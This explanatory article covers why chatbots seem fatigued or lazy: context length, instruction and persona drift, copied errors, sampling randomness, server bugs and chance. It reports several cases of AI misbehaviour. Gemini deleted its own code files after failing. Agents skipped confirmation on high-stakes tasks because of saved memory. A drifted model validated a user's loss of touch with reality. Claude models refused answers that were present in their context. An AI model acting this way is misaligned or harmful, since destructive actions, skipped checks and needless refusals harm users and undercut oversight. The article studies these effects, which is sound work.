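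Another part of *LEAPS* gives better evidence about length. The model learns a pattern from examples, such as how a particular chess player tends to move, and predicts the next case. A longer input contains more examples, so the task should get easier. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved slightly, from 1.51 at 8,000 tokens to 1.60 at 64,000, but then dropped to 1.17 at 128,000. Yen and colleagues used only 50 samples per dataset for the commercial models, so this drop could be noise, but the decline across all 30 models was statistically significant.

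### Why a new chat helps

A long text makes answers worse even in the very first message, before any work could have worn the model down. In nearly all of the experiments above, the model received the whole text in one request and had done nothing beforehand.

Chroma's most realistic experiment used 306 questions about a person's past conversations with an assistant, such as how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. The models received either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or just the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, which often declined to answer when they were uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 replied to the gardening question that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did. The model had received the entire history at once, so the error didn't come from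 a long day of work, as a user would probably assume.

The output that sounds most like an admission of tiredness also comes from Chroma. When it asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to copy out 5,000 words that were nearly all "golden", the reply included "I'm not in the mood. I need to chill out" and a plan to go to the beach, over and over. But Chroma counts this reply as a failure to attempt the task, so the model apparently hadn't begun the work. On similar tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of "-le-le-le" and what looked like part of a web address about sheriff's deputies in California. Outputs at this length had become erratic in general, and Qwen3-8B's happened to resemble an expression of mood.

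Waiting would not have helped in any of these cases, but shortening the text helps immediately. Du and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, another small open model, to recite the relevant information from a long input, then gave it only the recitation and the question. They compare this to "starting a new chat session in ChatGPT". On school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached with no filler.

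Stronger models gain less from a fresh context on ordinary work. Belcak and colleagues had coding and other agents write a handover note whenever their context reached a set length, then continue from the note in a fresh context. On six sets of long tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above its result with the full history, and the range for GPT-5.6 Sol was similar. On 500 real software problems, Opus 4.5 scored 70.0% with the full history, 74.8% with a fresh context about every 18,000 tokens, and 70.2% with a fresh context after every action.

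In these results, fresh contexts did little harm, but neither did the full history. Opus 4.5's context typically reached only about 32,000 tokens on a software problem, far below its limit of 200,000. If a coding session with a model this good goes wrong at that length, the cause is probably something other than the length of the context.

The gains were larger when the input itself was long. On questions about sets of documents averaging 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.5 improved from 65% to 84% when it searched the files and read only the passages it needed, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only one point. Some of Opus 4.5's improvement may come from extra reasoning, because it wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when searching and fewer than 500 when it read everything at once.

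Starting a new chat also has a drawback, since the model loses whatever the user or the harness doesn't carry over. One open model, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on the software problems under the tightest limit, mostly because its wordy output left little room to make progress between handovers. Belcak and colleagues found that the best handover notes repeat the original task almost word for word, state what the agent is doing and plans to do next, and include only the facts needed for the remaining work, rather than a summary of everything that has happened. A user can write the same kind of note before opening a new chat.

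Starting a new conversation can improve a model's answers, but waiting does not. People confuse the two because they tend to do both at once. Someone gives up on a muddled conversation in the evening, opens a new one the next morning, gets a good answer and credits the overnight break. They could have had the good answer that evening by opening the new conversation right away. Going back to the old conversation in the morning would not have helped, because its text would have been unchanged.

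A better answer in a new chat doesn't prove that length was the problem. The new chat also removes earlier mistakes that the model might copy and puts the instructions back near the question. It removes any sign that the context is almost full, and such signs can lead some models to take shortcuts. The second answer may also have been better by chance.

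## Why does a model drift from its instructions and repeat its own mistakes?

A model's answers depend on what its context contains as well as how long it is, so two conversations of the same length can end very differently. By the end of a session, the context may contain an instruction at odds with dozens of later messages, a guess the model made before it had all the facts, or an early mistake. Any of these can make the next answer worse, and the model may then seem to be losing concentration.

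### When later messages outweigh the system prompt

In prompt drift, a model follows its system prompt less closely as a conversation gets longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to respond with lots of joy. To test the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

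Across 200 conversations between two chatbots, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. LLaMA also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only pick up from that chatbot's messages. Fatigue might explain why a chatbot stops following its own instruction, such as to speak French, but not why it starts following another chatbot's, such as to be joyful.

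One obvious possible cause is attention dilution. Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one part of a smaller LLaMA model. The share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, after the other speaker's message had come in. If length alone mattered, the share should have fallen smoothly with every new token, so text from outside seems to dilute attention more than the model's own text does. This is only a correlation, but when the researchers increased a model's attention to the system prompt, it followed the prompt better, though it scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, especially in later rounds.

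Both chatbots are long outdated, but the problem has outlived them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites recent work by Robinette and colleagues in which models of several designs followed instructions less well as conversations grew. It is less clear that the decline goes on indefinitely. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levels off. They gave a small open model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next token. If these are $q_t$ for the small model and $p_t$ for GPT-4.1 at turn $t$, the drift is

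$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

This is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The researchers then fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, large gaps tend to shrink, and the drift settles around $-a/b$. For LLaMA-3.1-8B this level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6. A negative $b$ is weak evidence by itself, since random fluctuation around a constant value would also produce one, but either way the gap did not keep growing. The conversations were short, with only eight turns in one of the two experiments, so a slow decline over hundreds of turns could have been missed.

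### Drifting out of character

Training gives a chatbot a default character, the helpful assistant, but a model can drift away from it even without a system prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several authors from Anthropic, looked for this character in the internal activity of three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted its average activity in those roles from its average activity when it answered as itself. The difference is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment. Moving a model along the axis also changes its behavior. When the researchers pushed one model away from the assistant end and asked its name, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

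Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. If the number of turns were wearing the models down, they should have drifted in coding conversations too.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but for only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position, whereas a bad mood would be expected to linger. In one conversation, the user got Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information, then asked a series of ordinary questions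 that called for explanations. The model returned to its normal range, and when the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns.

Persona drift can do serious harm. Qwen told a simulated user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality." To limit drift, Lu and colleagues kept the model's activity from falling below a set point on the axis. This cut harmful answers to role-play tricks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary users don't have. Also, none of the three models tested was a frontier model.

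In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real work sessions, mostly coding, donated by users of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They copied each session at several points, asked each copy a side question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. After the filler, a model typically said it had no preferences, whereas after the real session it might pick Python.

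The shift was already there at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterward, so it didn't build up with work. Compaction made almost no difference across 169 cases, but a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner. The size of the effect is uncertain because the five families of AI judges that scored the answers disagreed even about its average direction. It also varied by model in a September 2026 extension, where Claude Opus 5 drifted the most, Claude Fable 5.1 less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

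These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found little drift in coding. But the two teams tested different models and measured different things, and a model can name a favorite language without being a worse programmer. Ding and colleagues found that the real sessions helped models continue the same task, probably because they contained the relevant files and error messages.

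### Answering before all the facts are in

People often tell a model what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how much this hurts a model's performance by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One is a school math problem: Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take him to have 60? In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the facts one at a time in later messages.

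Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop.

Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They defined a model's *aptitude* on an instruction as its 90th percentile score, roughly what it achieves on a good run, and its *unreliability* as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problems, but their scores on good and bad runs were now about 50 points apart, which could easily look to a user as if a capable model were having an off day.

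Models seem to drift mainly because they commit to an answer too early. If a model is told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but not that some melt, it may answer "three hours". When it is then told that 8 melt every hour, it has to discard that answer and work out that Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and Hayashi found that models instead relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. Results from translation support this explanation. Two models did about as well when they received a document a few sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, presumably because a new sentence rarely makes the earlier translations wrong.

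The problem appeared in conversations of just two messages, which makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. Additional reasoning didn't solve it either, since the performance of the two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others.

Newer models still have this weakness, to varying degrees. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, reports performance drops of up to about 30% when users revise their requests along the way. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested, and a model's rank on complete instructions didn't predict the size of its loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer, and at least one kept nearly all of its performance.

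The pattern over time also differs between models. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 on the second, then roughly leveled off, as GPT-4o did at a lower level. A Llama model got worse at every turn, which is closer to what we would expect from fatigue. But follow-up questions may be harder than first questions, and this test can't separate that effect from fatigue.

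### Copying earlier mistakes

A model's past errors can also make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect self-conditioning. The researchers gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and then one word per turn, whose number the model had to look up and add to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

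Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose during long runs, though even a small, constant rate would eventually ruin most of them. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one old mistake couldn't make every later turn count as a failure.

To separate the effect of errors from that of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even with a fully correct history, the drop came from length. Any further drop as they added errors had to come from the errors. Both effects lowered accuracy in smaller models. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history but became less accurate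 as the share of errors grew.

The models did worse after a bad history than after a good one of the same length. Tiredness can't explain the difference, because the researchers had written both histories.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its context. After a page full of wrong sums, the likely continuation is another wrong sum. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a related problem in which agents running on small models repeat a command right after seeing it fail.

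Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With their thinking mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The written reasoning didn't mention those answers, so the models apparently recalculated the total from scratch. Reasoning may help more here than in Laban and Hayashi's conversations because the model has all the numbers it needs, whereas a model that answers too early in those conversations is missing facts. Training may also have pushed these models toward correct results over likely continuations.

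It is harder to tell how often this happens in real work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of them looked like self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. Errors also don't always lead to more errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. An error followed by its correction may serve as an example of how to correct errors.

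### One wrong total and five ways to fix it

Suppose a user asks a model to keep a running total of expenses without tips, then enters four receipts one at a time. The model gets the first right but includes the tip on the second.

| Receipt | Correct total | Total after one slip | Total if the model copies the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch, 20 plus 4 tip | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Taxi, 30 plus 5 tip | 50 | 55 | 55 |
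| Dinner, 40 plus 8 tip | 90 | 95 | 103 |
| Taxi, 25 plus 5 tip | 115 | 120 | 133 |

If the model goes back to following the rule after its slip, the total stays 5 too high. If it copies the slip, the error grows with every receipt, and each reply that includes a tip makes the next more likely to include one too. Suppose the model keeps copying the slip and the user has a fifth receipt, for a coffee at 10 plus a tip of 2. The correct total would be 125, but the model is likely to give 145.

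**Waiting** changes nothing, since the conversation stays the same.

**Encouragement** such as "you're doing great, take your time" adds text but no information about tips. It might prompt the model to check its earlier sums, but even explicit requests to check are unreliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their total at every turn, Google's Gemma models improved at first but ran out of context sooner because the checking took up so much space. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

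Repeating the instruction would probably stop the model from adding more tips. But it might then add 10 to 133 and get 143, which is still 18 too high. Laban and Hayashi's results suggest how much the earlier conversation can affect later answers. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the facts came one at a time and 76.6 when a final message restated them all. It scored 90.9 when it received the same facts as a list with no conversation before it.

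**Deleting the error** works if the user removes all of it. If the user deleted only the second reply, the conversation would still contain the totals of 103 and 133, so the user has to return to the second receipt and have the model redo every reply from there. This is riskier if the model has also entered the totals in a spreadsheet, because deleting replies doesn't change the spreadsheet.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that had made a wrong entry while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. When the researchers changed the history to show the right entry but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of the next few entries that ended up correct fell from 50% to 44%. When they kept the error in the history and added a note identifying it and giving the correct value, the share was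 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. The user with the spreadsheet should therefore write that the last three tips were included by mistake and that the correct total is 115, then make sure the model corrects the spreadsheet too.

Starting a new conversation is the safest choice, provided the user pastes in the rule and all five receipts but none of the totals. A summary that includes "total so far: 133" would carry the error over. Saved memory can carry over habits in the same way. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that when users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the saved notes led the agents to skip it in later simulated tasks with much higher stakes.

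The mistake first appears in the second reply. The addition in the fourth reply is correct, since 103 plus 30 is 133. A user who thinks the model has grown careless because it is tired will probably suspect the latest reply and trust the early ones. That user would find the mistake sooner by reading from the top and checking each total against its receipt.

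## Why can the same prompt get a good answer once and a bad one the next time?

Two people can send a model the same text, and one can get a good answer while the other gets a bad one. Most of this variation comes from the way software picks each token, and some comes from faults in the service. A long context or a copied mistake can't explain the difference, because both contexts are identical. Someone who gets the bad answer one day and the good one the next may conclude that the model has good and bad days, as a colleague does.

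### How temperature sets the odds

A model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose a user's notes say that a meeting is on Monday, and the model is about to write the day. It gives "Monday" a score of 2, "Tuesday" 1 and "Friday" 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "Monday" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. A lower temperature makes the probabilities more unequal, and a higher one makes them more equal.

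| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Tuesday | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Friday | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, this model writes the wrong day a third of the time, even though it gives the right day the highest probability. A real model would usually give a fact in its context a much higher probability. But if each token has a 1% chance of being an unlikely choice, a reply of 500 tokens will contain about five. Most do no harm, because one word is often as good as another, but an unlucky choice near the start can ruin the answer. If the first line of a plan names the wrong method, the rest of the plan will probably follow it.

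Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the example at a temperature of 1, "Monday" and "Tuesday" together have 91.0%, so a top-p of 0.9 removes "Friday", as a top-k of 2 would. The software then rescales the remaining two probabilities to 73.1% and 26.9%. Top-p has the advantage of keeping very few tokens when they hold most of the probability and many when the probability is spread out.

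### Who can still change these settings

Developers used to adjust these numbers routinely, but they can't do so with the newest commercial models. In 2025, developers could still set temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Fable 5.1 instead returns an error if a request contains a non-default temperature or top-p, according to LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to models.

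Google deprecated all three settings on 21 July 2026. Two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore them, and later generations will reject requests that include them, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted them, and an example in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets its temperature to zero. But since 8 October, Google's developer service has redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A program written for the old model can therefore run without errors even though its temperature setting has no effect. If its answers become less consistent, the developer may well attribute the change to the model's mood.

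Developers get a reasoning effort setting instead. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* calls effort the control for thinking depth, speed and cost. More effort may make a right answer more likely, but it doesn't make the answer the same each time. People who run an open model on their own machines can still control every setting.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

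The same text often gets different replies even at a temperature of zero. At that setting, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so the reply should always be the same.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

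The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a real model these differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. But once one token differs, the two replies continue from different texts and can end up very different.

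The same prompt can get different answers because a server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although none of their text gets into it. Many engineers blamed the order in which a chip's parallel cores happen to finish their work. Thinking Machines showed that this isn't the main reason, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same output.

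When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also made processing slower. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that normal operation produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test, while the new mode produced only one output in every test.

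So the suspicion that a model behaves differently at busy times is partly right, but the different answers aren't necessarily worse. Neither group measured the quality of the answers, and rounding has no obvious tendency to favour bad ones. All 1,000 replies got Feynman's birthplace right, because Queens is in New York City.

### How a model gets stuck in a loop

Choosing the likeliest token every time also has a drawback, one researchers knew about before chatbots became popular. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Ari Holtzman and colleagues compared several ways of choosing tokens and found that methods that search for the most likely text produced bland, repetitive writing. In one example, such a method got stuck in a loop. Sampling from all the tokens produced the text that was hardest to follow, including an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of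 bird. Top-k sampling at a temperature of 0.7, a common choice at the time, also ended in repetition. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling as a compromise, though the text in their example of it still confused whales with birds.

A language model can get stuck in a loop because repeating text makes further repetition more likely. After a sentence has appeared twice in a row, a third copy is a reasonable guess, and after ten copies almost nothing else fits the pattern. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so it keeps repeating the sentence. At higher temperatures, each new token could break the loop, but this becomes less likely with each copy.

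Training affects how easily this happens. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between such loops and repetition in the training data. When they made a model attend less to repeated words during training, the loops became much rarer.

A few copies of a phrase are enough to start a loop, and they can appear early in a reply, so a model can start repeating itself without having run for long. Many people see this repetition as exhaustion, and one proposed index of AI "fatigue" measures it.

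### Gemini calls itself a disgrace

Much of the press took the best-known loop for an emotional breakdown. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*, users of Google's Gemini reported self-loathing replies between June and early August 2025. One person posted a reply in which Gemini failed to fix a coding problem and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe and "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025).

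One article collected by the AI Incident Database described a "total meltdown". Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) mentioned a "crisis of confidence". TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025) compared Gemini's replies to bad days at the office. On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Gemini for developers, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said "Gemini is not having that bad of a day".

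The number of repeats supports Kilpatrick. If each "I am a disgrace" had a 90% chance of leading to another, only about one loop in 7,800 would reach 86 copies. If the chance were 99%, 43% of loops would. So by that point the next copy was probably close to certain, as expected in a self-reinforcing loop. The earlier lines also repeat the same sentence, but the last noun names something bigger each time.

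But "looping bug" doesn't explain why the text was about disgrace. It also doesn't cover every case. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes a June screenshot in which Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted and then deleted the code files it had created. That wasn't repetition, and it did more damage than repeating "disgrace" 86 times. A plausible explanation is that, as with Replit's agent, the record of failed attempts made a confession likely. Kilpatrick gave no details that would confirm this or rule out something like distress inside the model.

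Some users suggested positive reinforcement as a remedy, according to Windows Central (2025), though a neutral change of subject might have worked just as well. Google DeepMind said it had updated the system while it worked on a permanent solution. When Android Authority asked Gemini about the problem, it replied that it had no feelings and that the trouble was just a bug, but this reply is no better as evidence than its earlier statement, "I am a disgrace."

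Later Gemini models still got stuck. *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer's post on Google's developer forum, reports that 3% to 5% of requests fell into endless reasoning when the team sent more than 100 at once. The model kept checking slightly different values until it reached its output limit, even at 32,000 tokens. This is the same kind of failure without the self-loathing, and the developer called it a stability issue. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* also warns that a temperature below 1.0 can cause looping. Holtzman and colleagues found a similar effect in far older models.

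### When the service itself was faulty

Users who think a model is having a bad week are sometimes right that its output has become worse. In August 2025, many developers complained that Claude was writing worse code. Some suspected that Anthropic was limiting quality to save computing power or had secretly changed the model, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or the time of day, and blamed three separate bugs.

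From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one developer could get a series of poor replies while a colleague with the same prompt had no trouble. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but on Amazon's cloud service, misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% of the total.

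On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers sometimes assigned a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had syntax errors.

**A faulty choice of token.** Also in late August, an update exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares Claude to run on those chips. Anthropic was using a fast, approximate version of top-k that was supposed to make errors only among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. In the meeting example, the software would remove the right answer, "Monday", even though the model had given it the highest probability. It would then choose "Tuesday" 73.1% of the time and "Friday" the rest.

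The third bug came and went in a way people would call moody. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the result could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Batch size depends on traffic, so other people's use of the service may have affected the quality of some answers, even though Anthropic had no policy of reducing quality. Anthropic fixed the problem by switching to an exact top-k, which was slightly slower.

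The bugs took weeks to find. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the trouble at first looked like normal variation in performance. Anthropic's tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed complaints that helped it isolate the bugs. Anthropic again had difficulty telling complaints from normal variation when other changes made Claude worse in the spring of 2026.

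### How many bad days come from chance

A model that never changes will still have bad days. Suppose it fails on 10% of tasks, each failure is independent of the others, and a user gives it 20 tasks a day. The probability of exactly $k$ failures in a day is

$$P(k) = \binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k}$$

The average is two failures a day, but the days differ a lot.

| Failures in 20 tasks | Probability | Days in a month of 21 working days |
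|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 2.6 |
| 1 or 2 | 55.5% | 11.7 |
| 3 or 4 | 28.0% | 5.9 |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 0.9 |

About once a month, the model fails on at least a quarter of the day's work, and on two or three other days it makes no mistakes at all. The user has a 31% chance of seeing three failures in a row during the month. Among 1,000 such users, about 43 have a day with five or more failures on any given date. If a few of them complain online, they will find others who had the same experience that day, which makes a common cause seem likely when there is none.

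Real failures aren't independent. Hard tasks often come together, and a model can copy its own mistakes within a conversation, so bad runs should be more common than this calculation implies. A fault like Anthropic's misrouting also produces bad runs. Anthropic didn't publish a failure rate, but suppose, for illustration, that a wrong server doubles it to 20% and a user stays on that server all day. That user would have a 37% chance of five or more failures, compared with 4.3% for everyone else.

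If 0.8% of users are on a wrong server, about 6% of these bad days happen to them, but if 16% are, 62% do. A user who has one bad day can't tell which situation they are in, because the same five failures are probably chance in the first and probably a fault in the second.

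## Why does a model seem lazier this month than last?

A copied mistake or an overlong context affects only one conversation, and bad luck in sampling evens out over time. If a model fails on 10% of tasks and a user gives it 420 tasks in a month, the user should see about 42 failures. Chance alone would produce 63 or more in about one month out of a thousand. So when new conversations keep going badly for weeks, the model, the software around it, the tasks or the user's expectations have probably changed.

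Many users say the model has become lazy, meaning that it could do the work but doesn't bother. These complaints led to a theory in 2023 that the time of year was responsible, and to an investigation in 2026 that found three separate causes.

### The winter break theory

In late November 2023, ChatGPT users began to complain that GPT-4 was leaving work unfinished. Science Times (2023) reported that one user got a reply the day after Thanksgiving telling them to fill in the remaining data themselves. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, and that the change wasn't intentional. People wondered how the model could have changed without an update.

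One answer was that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off big projects until the new year. This is possible, because ChatGPT receives the current date in hidden text, as SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* explains, and a model trained on human writing could associate December with shorter answers.

A developer named Rob Lynch tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model. He sent it the same coding task 954 times, half with a system prompt that gave the month as May and half with one that gave it as December. The responses averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less (quoted in Willison, 2023). According to a t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference was less than one in four million. TechRadar's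 *AI might take a 'winter break'* reported that the model was "about 5% less productive", but Lynch had measured length, and a shorter program can be just as good.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240. He also objected that reply lengths don't follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that a t-test assumes. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo found no significant difference with a test suited to such data.

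The objection about the bell curve is weaker than the failed replication, because with 477 replies per month a t-test usually works well even on lopsided data. Lynch's numbers imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630. If the effect was real and Arawjo collected 240 replies for each month, he had about a 96% chance of detecting it. TechRadar mentioned one successful reproduction, so the question wasn't completely settled, but the evidence for the effect is poor.

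A 5% difference also wouldn't explain the complaints. Arawjo thought it was too small for users to notice, and their complaints were about missing work, not slightly shorter replies. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that December texts in the training data might be less detailed, but that the small difference "could well just be due to chance".

Even if Lynch was right, GPT-4 was responding to a date in its prompt, not to exhaustion. He got the "December" answers by typing that month into the prompt, which he could have done in July, and typing "May" instead would have fixed the problem.

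A new version of the model is a more likely cause, since a version that tends to leave code unfinished would seem lazy as soon as it was released. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November and said it last updated ChatGPT's model on 11 November, shortly before the complaints spread. It also said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and how often they refuse, and that a change may affect only some prompts, which makes it hard to detect.

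OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo on 25 January 2024. *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024) described it as more thorough at tasks such as writing code and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", but The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't say what it had fixed. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy (Fortune, 2024). The winter break theory also predicts an improvement after the holidays, so the timing doesn't show whether that theory is right. But if the date in the prompt had been the problem, OpenAI could have removed it, which is much easier than releasing a new model.

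### Three changes to Claude Code

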